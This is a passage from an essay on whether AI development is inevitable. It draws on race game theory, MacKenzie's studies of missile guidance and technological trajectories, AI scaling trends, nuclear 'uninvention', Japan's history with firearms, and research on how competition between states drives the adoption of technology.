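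The executives didn't all think alike. Mustafa Suleyman of Microsoft AI wanted cultural, legal and political controls as well as technical ones, and a 2023 text by Dario Amodei of Anthropic was the most critical of faith in technology. Five of the seven writers showed more of that faith in their later text than in their earlier one. Google's Sundar Pichai stressed safety, fairness and accountability in 2020, and by 2025 he wanted policy that dealt with risks without slowing innovation. But two texts from each writer are weak evidence of a change of mind, and Pérez-Urbina notes that a writer may have had a different audience or purpose the second time. He didn't measure whether the texts persuaded anyone.

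### A race with China

According to the race argument, human rivalry makes AI development inevitable, because if one country holds back, its rival won't. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes how technology companies have promoted this idea in newspaper advertisements, white papers and congressional hearings. The AI Now Institute, a research organisation critical of large technology companies, finds that industry and national security figures use it to oppose competition and privacy rules and to argue for more government support for AI. Supporters of a moratorium on US state AI laws also warned that China would gain an advantage, according to an article in Lawfare.

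The race argument isn't false just because companies benefit from it. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh, a Cambridge researcher who worked with Transformer's writers on a paper about the subject, thinks people have overstated the race in general. But he reserves the phrase "dangerous fiction" for the idea of a race to decisive strategic advantage, a lead so great that the winner could dominate everyone else. He fears that governments that believe in such a race may start one.

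The legal scholars in Lawfare add that AI competition has no finish line and that competitors quickly copy one another's advances. If so, a country that slows its research for a year loses less than it would in a race. But the competition premise doesn't need a finish line, because a country could suffer for years from using AI less than its rivals do. Copying might even increase the pressure to use AI, because more countries would have capable systems.

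A simple example with invented numbers shows how a race can depend on what governments believe and still be real. Suppose two governments each gain 3 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gains 2 and the other gets nothing. Let p be the probability one government assigns to its rival holding back. Holding back is then worth 3p on average, and racing is worth 2p + 1(1 − p), or p + 1. Holding back is the better choice only if p is above one half.

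If advisers persuade each government that the other is certainly racing, both will race, and each will then have good evidence that its advisers were right. The claim was false at first, but pointing that out later won't stop the race. Each government would need a reason to believe that the other was ready to stop too.

Suppose racing alone is worth 4 instead of 2. Racing is then worth 3p + 1, which is always more than 3p, so each government races whatever it believes about the other. Ó hÉigeartaigh's argument matters most if the first set of numbers is closer to the truth. Believing in decisive strategic advantage makes the second set seem right, because racing alone then appears much more valuable.

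In September 2026 the United States and China used different names for their talks about AI. After a summit between Donald Trump and Xi Jinping, the United States announced a channel for dealing with AI incidents and a "Super Intelligence Dialogue", as Axios reported in *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. According to the American account, both sides agreed to the term. China said it valued the American use of the term, but its own statement referred to the "China-U.S. AI Dialogue", according to The Express Tribune's *China, US agree on trade, AI cooperation*.

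The American name suggests a single, overwhelmingly powerful technology that somebody will reach first, while the Chinese name could cover anything from chatbots to factory robots. Officials may have chosen the names for audiences at home, so it would be unwise to read much into the difference. The incident channel could matter more than either name, because if each government used it to learn how the other was handling dangerous systems, both would have better grounds for estimating p.

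### The danger of a hopeful story

STS scholars often want to replace stories of inevitability with ones in which people have a choice. Allan Dafoe, who directs frontier safety and governance at Google DeepMind, warns of a danger in this in the interview *Allan Dafoe on why technology is unstoppable*. He describes the criticism that treating human-level AI as certain deprives citizens of agency, and replies that a "naive model of what's possible" does not help reformers. He argues that some systems fully offset people's efforts to change them, so reformers should put their effort where it will have a lasting effect.

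A campaign for an industry-wide rule, for example, might achieve more than years spent persuading one company not to sell an AI system. Dafoe expects military and economic competition to push societies towards powerful technologies, but thinks people can influence who develops them, how, and what they are used for first.

His warning also applies to some well-meant corrections. In *AI Narrative Breakdown*, Rehak (2025) wants people to see AI as a tool that humans direct and society must govern. This picture usefully keeps responsibility with the companies that make and use AI. But if AI did come to make most important decisions, people confident that it was only a tool might have done little to prepare.

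Dafoe's advice works only if someone can tell which parts of the future are hard to change. His employer is one of the companies that benefit when the public thinks AI's arrival is hard to change. Without evidence of how strong competition is in each case, reformers could waste their effort on a hopeless campaign or give up on one they could have won.

### Do warnings mobilise people or make them resigned?

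Warnings of disempowerment are also pictures of the future, but they aren't imaginaries in Jasanoff's sense, because nobody wants the future they describe. A fear can still become part of an imaginary. In nuclear policy, American officials combined the fear of a runaway atom with the promise that the state would contain it. Kulveit and colleagues describe the danger of disempowerment in detail but only outline the institutions that might prevent it, so readers may come away with a much clearer idea of how people could lose control than of how they could keep it.

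Dotson (2015), in *Technological Determinism and Permissionless Innovation as Technocratic Governing Mentalities*, argues that the belief that technological change is inevitable sustains itself. People who think technology follows its own course leave the decisions to companies and experts, so technology seems to develop without public input. For example, he writes, the word "agribusiness" helped make industrial farming look like an inevitable next stage in the mid-twentieth-century United States and contributed to a shift in farm policy towards large corporations. Dotson doubts that more case studies from science and technology studies would dispel this belief, because everyday life keeps confirming it. His argument is plausible, but he doesn't measure how often the belief makes people passive.

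An opinion poll couldn't show whether the warning moves people to act or makes them give up, because both groups might say that AI will probably take away people's influence. An experiment could tell them apart by measuring what they do next. Researchers would randomly assign people to read the warning alone, the same warning with an account of measures that might work, or an article on another subject. They would ask how likely readers thought disempowerment was and, separately, whether anyone could prevent it. Then they would offer readers a chance to give part of their payment to a campaign or write to a legislator, and check some months later whether they had done anything more.

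If people who read only the warning did more than those who read the unrelated article, the warning would have mobilised them. If they thought disempowerment more likely but less preventable, and did less, it would have made them resigned. If only the version with remedies led people to act, campaigners should keep the warning but change how they present it.

Such warnings may matter more for their effect on engineers and officials than on the general public. A voter who loses hope might stay at home on election day, but an engineer might take a job automating other people's work, on the Mechanize essay's reasoning that somebody else would do it anyway. Researchers would therefore also need to follow the career choices of these specialists after they had read the warnings, because a few hundred who had lost hope could affect AI more than many thousands of mobilised readers.

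## Missile guidance and AI scaling: whether trends run by themselves

An engineer who automates other people's work because somebody else would do it anyway assumes that progress doesn't depend on any particular person. That assumption looks safest where progress follows a smooth curve. In *Inventing Accuracy* (1990), MacKenzie studied one such curve, the improvement in nuclear missile accuracy over about thirty years. He followed missile guidance through a succession of weapons and concluded that greater accuracy was neither natural nor inevitable, although many people thought it would keep improving whatever anyone wanted.

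### From Atlas to Trident

Engineers measure a missile's accuracy by its circular error probable, the radius of a circle around the target within which half the warheads should land. *Range and Guidance Accuracy Capability of the Atlas Missile System* (June 1960) put this radius at 1.25 nautical miles, or about 2,300 metres, for an early American missile with inertial guidance and a range of about 5,500 nautical miles. By 1991 the Congressional Budget Office was using figures of 200 metres for Minuteman III and 100 metres for the newer Peacekeeper (reproduced in Mehuron's *Characteristics for Nuclear Weapon Systems, Circa 2006*).

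Inertial guidance works without outside signals. Instruments inside the missile measure every change in its speed and direction, and a computer adds them up to calculate its position. Small errors therefore accumulate, and a gyroscope that drifts slightly can send the warhead far off course. Charles Stark Draper, who ran the Instrumentation Laboratory at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, spent much of his career reducing that drift. He also taught military officers, some of whom later managed missile programmes and became his customers.

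The Atlas report shows that the Air Force didn't always put accuracy first. A rival system, in which ground stations tracked the missile by radio and corrected its course, had an error of only 0.44 nautical miles at the same range. The Air Force moved to inertial guidance anyway, because an enemy could jam the radio signals or bomb the stations. Draper and others then had to recover the lost accuracy.

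Accuracy matters a great deal against a missile in a concrete silo but hardly at all against a city. The distance at which an explosion destroys a given target grows only with the cube root of its power, so halving the miss distance helps as much as making the bomb eight times as powerful. The Budget Office gave one Peacekeeper warhead a 76% chance of destroying its target, compared with 26% for one Minuteman III warhead, although the Peacekeeper warhead was also more powerful.

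The Air Force wanted to destroy Soviet missiles in their silos, so it kept paying for better guidance. The Navy at first presented its submarine missiles as a force that would survive a surprise attack and could then destroy cities, which required much less accuracy. Later it wanted a share of the Air Force's mission. The Budget Office put the error of the Navy's Trident D5 at 150 metres, while the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies' *Design Characteristics of United States Missiles* (2012) lists it as 91 metres.

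Such figures are estimates, partly because nobody could test a missile on its wartime route to the Soviet Union. The Air Force mostly tested its long-range missiles from California to a Pacific atoll, whereas in a war they would have flown over the Arctic. Its engineers had to argue that the Pacific results would hold for the Arctic route, and some critics weren't convinced. The services also had to decide how many test flights to pay for, and fewer flights would have made it harder for designers to find the remaining errors.

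Airlines also used inertial navigation, but they had little need for ever greater accuracy. Once a system could bring an airliner safely across an ocean, they cared more about reliability and cost. MacKenzie uses the contrast to show that better gyroscopes don't lead to greater accuracy in every application. This is his best evidence, because the airlines and the missile builders drew on much the same knowledge but pursued different goals.

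Some people thought accurate missiles were dangerous because they might tempt a government to strike its enemy's missiles first. In *Knowing Machines*, MacKenzie (1996) writes that these critics often felt unable to object because they assumed no arms control agreement could stop the trend toward greater accuracy, and that their failure to oppose the trend helped make it possible. Their opposition might still have failed, since the Soviet Union was also improving its missiles and a limit would have needed both American and Soviet consent.

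### A trajectory as an institution

Economists who study technology call a lasting pattern like this a natural trajectory. MacKenzie objects that the phrase suggests a thrown stone, which keeps moving by itself once it has been thrown. He argues that a technological trajectory is an institution, and compares it to money, which works only while enough people believe it will keep working. People expect the pattern to continue, build it into their plans and gain a stake in keeping it going. He accepts that technical change can have momentum, "but never momentum of its own".

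MacKenzie's most detailed example is the supercomputer. From the mid-1960s to the early 1980s, people in the industry broadly agreed on how quickly these machines would improve, for instance that they would become ten times faster every five years. The ETA10's designer told MacKenzie that he had therefore decided to make it ten times as fast as its predecessor. A microchip expert told the designer to expect chips about four times as fast, so he got the remaining factor of 2.5 by making several processors work at once.

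The forecast encouraged designers to build faster machines, but it also limited how much faster they tried to make them. A still faster machine would have cost more and been more likely to fail, and few customers would pay over $20 million. Designers who expected their rivals to improve speed tenfold had little reason to risk aiming for a twentyfold improvement.

MacKenzie made the same argument about Moore's law, the regular doubling of the number of components on the most advanced microchips. Companies relied on it when they decided which chips to develop and whether to build a factory, which by the mid-1990s cost about $1 billion. If every company plans for a doubling and spends accordingly, the doubling is much more likely to happen. But he wrote that he knew of hardly any published research on what determined the pattern, so his account was a plausible extension of the supercomputer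 case and not a separate finding.

He doesn't claim that expecting a trend is enough to produce it. In the 1960s many people predicted that airliners would keep getting faster, as they had for decades. Concorde later showed that supersonic passenger flight was technically possible, but too few customers would pay for it. Only two airlines ever flew Concorde commercially, and most passengers today fly no faster than passengers did in the 1960s.

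Competition can give people a good reason to keep up a trend. MacKenzie observes that a powerful argument for mechanising work has been that other firms and countries will do it, and a firm that doesn't will go out of business. That argument is nearly the competition premise, and he treats it partly as a self-fulfilling belief. But he also criticises David Noble for separating managers' wish for control from their wish for profit. He argues that a firm that pursued control at the expense of profit would shrink or fail unless something protected it. Many American machine-tool makers later lost out to Japanese rivals that cared less about controlling their workers.

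His criticism makes the machine-tool case less comforting. Air Force money let American firms ignore their competitors for a time, but the competitors were still there when that money was no longer enough to protect the firms. Even a trend that depends on people's choices can be very hard to leave if rivals choose to continue it.

### The price of the next step

AI has a trend that looks more like a law of nature than missile accuracy ever did. Researchers have found that a language model's errors fall predictably as its developers use more computing and data to train it. They call such a regularity a scaling law, and a simple version has this form:

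L(C) = E + A·C^(−α)

Here C is the amount of computing, and the formula assumes that the model and its training data grow in step with it. L is the model's error, measured by how badly it predicts text it hasn't seen. E is the part of the error that no amount of computing would remove. Researchers estimate the constants A and α from smaller models, then use the formula to predict how a larger one will perform.

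If α is 0.05, each tenfold increase in computing removes about 11% of the remaining removable error. Halving that error would take about a million times as much computing. If one training run cost $1 billion, the next two tenfold increases would raise the cost to $10 billion and then $100 billion at the same prices. Cheaper chips and better methods reduce these costs, but people have to develop those too.

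A company can use the formula to estimate what it would get for its money, but not to predict whether anyone will spend that money. The formula also gives a model's error in predicting text, which doesn't measure how useful the model is. Investors are paying for software, and a model that predicts text slightly better may be much better at writing it or no better at all.

This makes scaling only partly like Moore's law as MacKenzie describes it. If every investor lost faith in AI, the measured relation between computing and error would still hold, but nobody would pay for the computing needed to reduce error further. Belief affects how far and how fast companies scale. It can't improve the relation itself, although it can attract researchers who might find methods with a better one.

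### The trend on Epoch's index

Epoch AI combines the results of many tests into one scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, scores 130, and GPT-5, from August 2025, scores 150. In September 2024, OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before they answer. The best score has risen by 14 points a year since then. Claude Fable 5 reached 162 in June 2026.

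In a separate analysis, Epoch AI found that the best models improved by about 8 points a year before April 2024 and about 15 afterwards. The change roughly coincided with the arrival of reasoning models and a greater emphasis on reinforcement learning, in which a model learns by trial and reward. Someone who extended the earlier trend from Claude 3.5 Sonnet would have expected a score of about 146 by June 2026, which would have been only half the gain that companies actually made.

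Reasoning may not explain the whole difference. Models without this feature improved by only 6 points a year, but that rate covers March 2023 to February 2025. The faster rate comes mostly from a later period, when companies were spending much more.

A determinist could reply that the line got steeper, and that researchers find a new method whenever an old one reaches its limits. This is reasonable to expect while thousands of well-paid people are looking for new methods, but less so if their employers run short of money or decide to stop. The change in slope shows that the pace of progress depends on what companies try, but it doesn't show that progress is fragile.

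Progress would also continue if companies stopped buying more chips, because better software lets them reach the same capability with less computing. Epoch AI studies how much of the gain comes from software and how much from added computing. AI systems now do some of the research that improves the software. In *Fable and Mythos 5.2*, Zvi cites an estimate by METR, which tests AI systems, that AI has sped up AI research inside Anthropic by a factor of about 1.9. A frozen chip budget would therefore slow progress but might not stop it for years.

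### Knowledge that lapses

The other half of the determinist case is that nobody can take an invention back. In *Tacit Knowledge, Weapons Design, and the Uninvention of Nuclear Weapons*, MacKenzie and Spinardi (1995) tested this claim on nuclear weapons, an especially hard case. From the history of how the bomb spread and the recollections of its designers, they concluded that designers depend on tacit knowledge, the judgement and habits that people can't fully write down, much as a cyclist can't explain how to balance.

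The case of Klaus Fuchs shows how much a document can leave out. In June 1945 Fuchs, a physicist at Los Alamos, gave a Soviet courier a description of the American atomic bomb with a detailed diagram. Soviet scientists didn't test their own until August 1949. They spent some of those four years learning to do what the diagram showed, but they also had to build a reactor and make plutonium, so missing skill can't explain the whole delay. Dennis, in *Tacit Knowledge as a Factor in the Proliferation of WMD*, lists the other things a country needs, including nuclear material, computing power, money, a test site and institutions able to run a huge construction project.

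MacKenzie and Spinardi argue that if states stopped designing nuclear weapons and the last designers died without training successors, the weapons would in a qualified sense have been uninvented. Anyone who wanted them again would have to do something closer to inventing them than copying them. The claim needs qualifying because the new designers would know that a bomb was possible and would have many of the old documents.

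This partly happened at American laboratories after the United States stopped nuclear testing in 1992. Gusterson (2005) describes how they tried to train new scientists to maintain weapons they could never test. Even a new glue in an ageing warhead could frighten a design team, because nobody was sure the warhead would still work. These laboratories were rich and had experienced staff, so skills could presumably lapse faster in a country that disbanded its design teams.

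Ritchie (2023), in *Irreversibility and Nuclear Disarmament*, treats the erosion of these skills as only one part of undoing a weapons programme. A government would also have to dispose of the materials, close or convert the institutions and change what the weapons mean to people.

### When the knowledge is a file

In a passage quoted by Physics Today, MacKenzie and Spinardi define explicit knowledge as what people can put into words or symbols and so copy by impersonal means, "such as in written documents or computer files". A trained AI model is a computer file. Making it may have taken years of skill, but whoever copies the file gets the result without that skill, and the copy doesn't age as a warhead does. PYMNTS's *Anthropic's Claude Tops AI Rankings as OpenAI Limits Cyber Model* reports that the Chinese company Baidu published the weights of a new model in November 2026.

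Once a model's files are public or stolen, the need for tacit knowledge therefore does almost nothing to stop the model from spreading. It might still slow the spread of the ability to train new models. Engineers probably need experience to recognise when a costly training run is going wrong or which data to leave out, and published papers are unlikely to teach all of that. A newcomer also needs vast numbers of chips and vast amounts of electricity, just as a would-be nuclear state needs plutonium.

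So far, this barrier looks low for companies that can get the chips. Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot released in July 2026, scores 157 on the index. The best American models first passed that level in March, so Moonshot was about four months behind. The scores are uncertain by two or three points in either direction, so the real gap could be somewhat longer or shorter, but it is far shorter than the four years between Fuchs's package and the Soviet test.

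AI would also be harder to uninvent than the bomb. If all companies stopped training models for thirty years, their engineers would retire and many of their skills would lapse. But the old models would still run on working computers, and a new generation could use them to learn much of what the engineers had written down. That store of knowledge would be larger and easier to query than old nuclear test reports.

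The argument about lapsed skills applies more directly to the people AI replaces, such as the hospital staff who used to draw up rotas. If nobody does their work for a generation, people who want to take it up again will have to relearn it without teachers. MacKenzie and Spinardi offered uninvention as a reason for hope about nuclear weapons, but when applied to human work, it gives the irreversibility premise some support.

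### Progress and adoption

Kulveit and colleagues' argument depends on AI becoming better and cheaper than people in most roles. The missile and supercomputer cases count against assuming that this will happen by itself, because each further advance needs researchers to find it and somebody to pay for it. They give less reason to expect that people will stop doing either. Companies may keep paying because they fear their rivals. The trend would then depend on competition, and the disempowerment argument would be only slightly weaker.

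Whether AI could replace people on a large scale without further progress depends partly on how good today's systems are. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, reports that Epoch AI gave six models tasks from its own work. None of them, including the two at the top of its index, met the standard it expects of employees. Epoch AI's work may be unusually demanding, but if the result is typical of skilled jobs, substitution on the scale that Kulveit and colleagues describe still requires better models, and the people who fund AI development could decide not to build them.

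That decision would change much less where existing systems are good enough. A firm whose rival answers customers' questions with a cheap chatbot would face the same pressure whether or not anyone trained another model. Even if all training stopped for ten years, firms could spend that time adopting the systems that already existed.

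## Japan, firearms and Perry's ships: when competition forces adoption

Whether firms would have to adopt existing AI systems depends on what happens to firms that refuse. The best-known story of refusing a technology is about Japan. According to Kirkus Reviews' 1979 summary of Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun*, the Japanese abandoned firearms after 1637 and did without them for over 200 years, until American warships arrived. Perrin, who taught English at Dartmouth College, thought this proved that people can control technology. Allan Dafoe tells much the same story to argue that such control lasts only until a stronger rival arrives. Japanese historians reject the claim that Japan abandoned firearms, which weakens both arguments.

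### A century of guns

By tradition, Portuguese travellers brought the first matchlocks, guns fired with a burning cord, to Japan in 1543. Japanese smiths were making copies within two years. The country was then divided among rival lords, the daimyo, who were almost constantly at war. In 1592 the Date family's force for the invasion of Korea included 100 gunners among 250 soldiers. In 1600 the family sent 1,200 gunners to the battle of Sekigahara, almost half of its force.

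Morillo (1995), in *Guns and Government*, uses Japan, where guns arrived only in 1543, to test whether guns created mass infantry armies and stronger governments. In Europe, guns and strong states developed together over several centuries, so historians can't easily tell which produced the other. If guns were the cause, both changes should have appeared in Japan well after 1543, but Morillo concludes that they were already under way when guns arrived. He argues that foot soldiers can stand up to cavalry only if each man trusts his neighbours not to run. In his account, this trust usually comes from drill, and only a government with money and authority can keep enough men together to drill them.

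The test requires a clearer date for the arrival of firearms in Japan than the evidence provides. Simpler handguns had reached Japan before 1543, and some historians think Asian traders and pirates brought matchlocks before the Portuguese did. But these early guns were rare, so they can't easily explain changes in how lords governed whole domains.

If Morillo is right, war eliminated many domains, but good administration did more than any particular weapon to help the others survive. Competition was as fierce as the competition premise supposes, yet it mainly rewarded a way of organising people. The same could happen with AI, since two companies can rent the same system and the one that reorganises its work better may drive out the other.

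### What became of the guns

Tokugawa Ieyasu won the battle of Sekigahara in 1600, and his family ruled Japan as shoguns until the 1860s. After a last major uprising in 1637–38, the country had more than two centuries without serious war. The shogunate tried to confine gunmaking to the town of Nagahama, and later paid the gunsmiths there whether they made guns or not. Sakai, another centre, made 3,883 guns in 1653 but only about 500 a year by around 1700, and some estimates are lower. The lords also had to spend alternate years in the capital, Edo, and leave their wives and heirs there as hostages, an expense that left them less money for arms.

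But guns didn't disappear. Enomoto (2018), in *Giving Up the Gun?*, sets out the objections Japanese historians have raised against Perrin since the 1980s. In 1588 Japan's ruler, Toyotomi Hideyoshi, ordered villagers to hand over their swords, bows, spears and guns. His officials mostly wanted the swords, because carrying one was a mark of warrior rank. In 1687 villagers in the Matsumoto domain owned more than 1,000 guns, while the domain's warriors had 200. In one mountain district, 955 households had 436 guns in 1745 and 586 in 1836. By one estimate, the whole country had 150,000 to 200,000.

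The main change was in how people used guns. Villagers treated them as farm tools for killing boar and deer or scaring them off the crops, and even rioters seldom used them against people. Villagers around Edo began to see guns as weapons again only in the 1840s, because they were worried about masterless samurai and other strangers. American farmers similarly found new uses for the car, though Japanese villagers lived under a government that punished violence severely.

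Even without these corrections, Perrin's conclusion went too far. Dartmouth Alumni Magazine's *a giant step back* (1979) doubted that an oddity from a closed feudal country at peace could show that technology is controllable. Military demand for guns fell because the wars had ended and one government could stop the lords from rearming. A passage quoted in lupusyonderboy's *Putting the genie back in the barrel (part 4)* adds that once the lords couldn't get guns, the shogunate had no need to make them. The case is good evidence that a ruler who has defeated every rival can keep weapons scarce, but it provides little evidence about whether rivals can give up a weapon while they are still fighting.

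The same facts weaken Dafoe's version. He told 80,000 Hours in an interview that Japan "sort of uninvented" firearms and lost the technology, but Japan kept its matchlocks. It had little reason to improve them, while European states kept fighting one another and building better weapons. Competition still explains the difference, but Japan wasn't refusing a weapon it needed.

### Perry's arrival

In 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived in Japan with steamships that could move against the wind and guns that could shell the shore. He demanded that Japan open to trade and said he would return for an answer the following year with more ships.

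Fifteen years of political struggle followed. Some outlying domains had kept enough independence to help overthrow the shogunate, and in 1868 a new government took power in the emperor's name. It sent people abroad to study Western industry, and within a few decades Japan was a major military power. Dafoe concludes that Japan could go its own way only as long as the Western powers chose to leave it alone. His interviewer, Rob Wiblin, adds that the sea had protected Japan, and that a country on the plains of central Asia would have felt the pressure much sooner.

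This second half of the story holds up well, and it is the kind of case the disempowerment paper lacks, in which a large society tried to stay different and was forced to change. But Japan had cut itself off from most foreign trade and missed all of the early Industrial Revolution. A country that bought AI from abroad but limited what the AI could decide would not fall behind in the same way. The gun laws also matter less than Perrin's title suggests, because no number of matchlocks would have made up for the lack of steam engines.

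The fate of the samurai complicates the reliance premise. Under the Tokugawa, about 6% of the population were samurai, and most lived on stipends from their lords. The stipends continued through two centuries in which the samurai had no wars to fight. After 1868 the new government raised an army of conscripts, ended the stipends and, in 1876, banned samurai from wearing swords.

Japan kept supporting the samurai long after their original purpose had gone, and stopped once foreign competition made the cost harder to justify. The samurai also ran the administration and held most of the military power, so they had a much stronger position than citizens who live on payments from an AI-funded state. But the case suggests that the reliance premise may depend on the competition premise. Rulers might keep supporting people they don't need until they are threatened by a rival that spends the money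 on something else.

### What forces people through the door

The image of technology as an open door, which Jedlička takes from Roland, goes back at least to the historian Lynn White in 1962. Scholars have often used it against technological determinism. Dafoe accepts that technology only opens the door, but replies that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

Dafoe published the theory behind this reply in 2015 under the name military-economic adaptationism. Because scholars mostly used "technological determinism" to criticize other people's work, he first separated several claims that the label covers. One is technological politics, the claim that people build their aims into physical things. His example is the straight boulevards of Paris, which planners wanted partly so that cavalry could reach riots quickly. Others are Hughes's technological momentum and Winner's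 gloomier view that inventions have so many unintended consequences that societies drift without anyone in control.

These claims don't explain why societies have moved in similar directions over very long periods, towards greater use of energy, faster transport and stronger materials. Dafoe's own mechanism does, in three steps:

1. Variation: groups organise themselves in different ways, and one of them takes up a new technology.
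2. Advantage: the technology makes that group richer or stronger.
3. Displacement or imitation: the other groups lose resources to it, or copy it to avoid losing them.

Competition can produce an outcome without anyone wanting it. Dafoe describes several layers of selection, with personal and cultural choices fairly free at the bottom. Economic competition limits which of those choices can spread, military competition limits which economies can last, and the natural environment limits all of them. A town can choose its own music for centuries, but if it chooses a weak army, it may eventually lose that freedom to a neighbour.

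When competition forces adoption, it usually does so without conquest. Dafoe explains this with vicarious selection, an idea he takes from a historian of aviation. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel to find its faults without crashing an aeroplane. Governments and companies likewise imagine how they might lose to a rival, and change before it happens.

This makes the theory more realistic but harder to test. As Dafoe acknowledges, an observer could just as well say that belief in capitalism or military greatness causes the change. A wind tunnel is useful because engineers can check its results against real flights, but a board that adopts AI for fear of being left behind may have no such check.

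Dafoe limits his claim in two ways. He says military competition has become much weaker in the modern era, although warnings about national security still move governments to act. He also says competition explains broad patterns over long periods much better than it explains any single decision.

Parliament decided on a national electricity grid in 1926, so one of his examples needs correcting. He says Britain kept its local systems until the Second World War, when they became too expensive.

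### Close studies and long histories

The historian Thomas Misa pointed out in 1988 that scholars who study large regions and long periods tend to find that machines shape society, while those who study particular firms or inventors tend to find people making choices. Dafoe sees the same pattern and thinks both groups can be right. He compares them to scientists who study waves. Wind and thrown stones make ripples, but someone who watches for months will notice that the sea also rises and falls with the moon.

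A simple calculation shows how this can happen. Suppose two countries are equally rich, and one adopts a technology that makes its economy grow two percentage points faster each year. After five years it is only about 10% richer than the other, and many other events of those years would matter more to a historian. After a century it is about seven times as rich, and the other country's reasons for not adopting the technology may seem minor.

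If AI gave the richer country an advantage of 20 percentage points a year, that country would reach the sevenfold lead in about 11 years instead of a century, and a government would have far less time to respond. This is an illustration, not a forecast, because no economy has ever gained such an advantage from one technology.

Long histories have gaps too, because they usually measure what competition rewards, such as energy and output. Two countries can end up with the same railways and power stations while one is a democracy and the other a dictatorship. The disempowerment argument is about that kind of difference, so a long-run trend in technology doesn't settle it.

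### Two centuries of rivalry and adoption

Japan is one case, so it can't show how often international competition speeds up adoption. Milner and Solstad, in *Technological Change and the International System*, tested the link on 20 technologies, including railways, telephones and tractors, in nearly 160 countries from 1820 to 2008. New technologies usually meet resistance at home, where established industries lobby against them. They reason that a government that feels safe may give in to the lobbying, while one that expects trouble abroad has more reason to overrule it.

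In their model, the pressure on a government is τ = p/γ, where p is the probability of a dispute with another country and γ is how widely countries differ in strength. For example, suppose possible rivals are spread evenly between −γ and γ on a scale of strength, and a technology raises a country's own strength by 0.1. The country overtakes 5% of its rivals if γ is 1, and 20% if γ is 0.25. The same technology is therefore worth more when countries are more evenly matched.

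To measure how evenly matched they were, Milner and Solstad used each state's average share of six resources: population, city population, soldiers, military spending, iron and steel, and energy. They combined the shares into a standard index of concentration:

S = √[(Σπᵢ² − 1/n) / (1 − 1/n)]

where πᵢ is the share held by state i and n is the number of states. S is 0 if all states are equal and 1 if a single state has everything.

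They then compared S with the yearly growth in the use of each technology per person, allowing for wars, type of government and how widely other countries already used the technology. When S fell by one standard deviation, from 0.28 to 0.24, expected growth rose by about 31%, from 4.26% to 5.6% a year. Over ten years, use per person would grow by 72% instead of 52%. The link became about 20% stronger when they left out televisions and cash machines, which are of little help against a foreign threat. Changes in concentration also helped to predict later changes in adoption, but not the reverse.

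The evidence is weaker than it looks. The main test has more than 82,000 observations but fewer than 200 separate values of S, because S is the same for every country in a given year. In a version with one observation per year, allowing for the worldwide spread of democracy reduced the estimated effect by more than a third.

The size of the effect matters more to the competition premise than its precision. By the same estimate, if power became more concentrated by one standard deviation, adoption would still grow by about 2.9% a year. Countries kept taking up new technologies when rivalry was weak, presumably because they were useful, so less rivalry between states might slow the spread of AI but probably wouldn't stop it. The competition premise also requires that slow adopters lose wealth or independence, which Milner and Solstad didn't test.

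Their case study shows how the pressure can work without an attack. The Swedish parliament had rejected state funding for railways for more than 25 years, and private schemes had failed. The Crimean War broke out in October 1853, a few months after Perry reached Japan. The fighting was more than a thousand miles from Sweden, but legislators began to discuss railways as a matter of defence, and the state soon started building them. By the early 1870s, railways took almost 15% of government revenue. The index had fallen by only a third of a standard deviation between 1845 and 1853, so the war itself probably mattered more than the gradual shift in power.

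### When competition leaves little choice

Competition leaves people little choice but to adopt a technology when the technology quickly gives its users a large advantage, nothing else does the same job, there are many rivals, and no authority can make them all hold back. Japan met these four conditions to different degrees in different periods.

| Condition | Domains at war, 1570s | Japan at peace, around 1700 | Japan after 1853 |
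|---|---|---|---|
| Large, quick advantage | Large, but took decades | Small, with no wars to win | Large and immediate |
| No substitute | Partly: spears and bows still worked | No: swords and old guns were enough | Yes |
| Many rivals | Yes | No: one family dominated the lords | Several Western powers |
| No authority to enforce restraint | Yes | No: the shogunate enforced it | Yes |

A technology that meets only some of the conditions can still spread, but people have more freedom to limit it. Nuclear power had substitutes, for example, and human cloning offers no quick advantage. The shogunate could restrain every lord in Japan, but its authority did not extend to foreign ships.

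### AI among firms

Most firms have many rivals, and new ones can enter the market. How much AI helps a rival, and how quickly, varies a great deal. A translation agency whose customers compare prices online could lose most of them within a year to a rival that automates. A funeral director in a small town probably wouldn't, because families choose a firm they know and rarely compare speed.

Many firms also have a substitute for handing decisions to AI, which is to use it under human supervision. A law firm could let AI draft its contracts and have lawyers check them. It would give up some speed but gain most of the savings. The competition premise is about firms that keep people in charge, and these may trail their rivals by much less than firms that refuse AI altogether. This substitute will get worse if AI improves to the point where lawyers rarely find a mistake and checking becomes most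 of the cost.

Among firms, the condition that most often fails is that no authority governs all the competitors. A government can require every bank in the country to have a person approve large loans, much as Parliament once bound every mill owner, and can apply the same rule to foreign banks that lend to its citizens. It has less control over exporters, which must compete abroad with firms that follow other rules. Competition among firms is therefore less of an obstacle than it seems if governments are willing to act, which depends partly on how much they fear other states.

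### AI among states

No authority can compel powerful states to limit their use of AI. They can make agreements, but each has to judge whether the others are complying, and software is much easier to hide than a fleet.

The advantage from AI could be large and quick in some military tasks. An AI system that finds weaknesses in an enemy's computers faster than people can repair them might matter within days. Running a tax office with AI would strengthen a state much more slowly, through lower costs and perhaps faster growth. A government could therefore have little choice about using AI in cyber defence but plenty about using it in its courts. Kulveit and colleagues' argument covers both, even though the pressure to adopt AI is very different in each.

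Some states also have protection that doesn't depend on matching every new weapon. Wiblin points out that Britain has nuclear weapons and friendly neighbours, and doesn't plan its cities or housing around the threat of invasion. A nuclear arsenal protects such a country much as the sea protected Japan. That protection would fail if AI allowed an enemy to find and destroy the arsenal before it could be used, just as steamships made the sea a weaker barrier. States without nuclear weapons or a reliable ally are at greater risk if they fall behind.

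The clearest difference between states and firms is that there are far fewer states. Only a few states can build the most advanced AI, and so few governments can negotiate in a way that thousands of companies can't. But many more states can use AI that others have built, so an agreement among the builders wouldn't remove the pressure on other states to adopt it.

### Time, bargains and the choice of form

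Critics of Dafoe's theory can reply that selection among states works only if enough of them fail over a long enough period. There are only about 200 states, and they rarely disappear. Japan stayed largely isolated for over two centuries, and even after Perry's ships arrived in 1853, it recognized the danger, changed and survived. If states usually have that long, they can try many arrangements before competition forces them to give any up.

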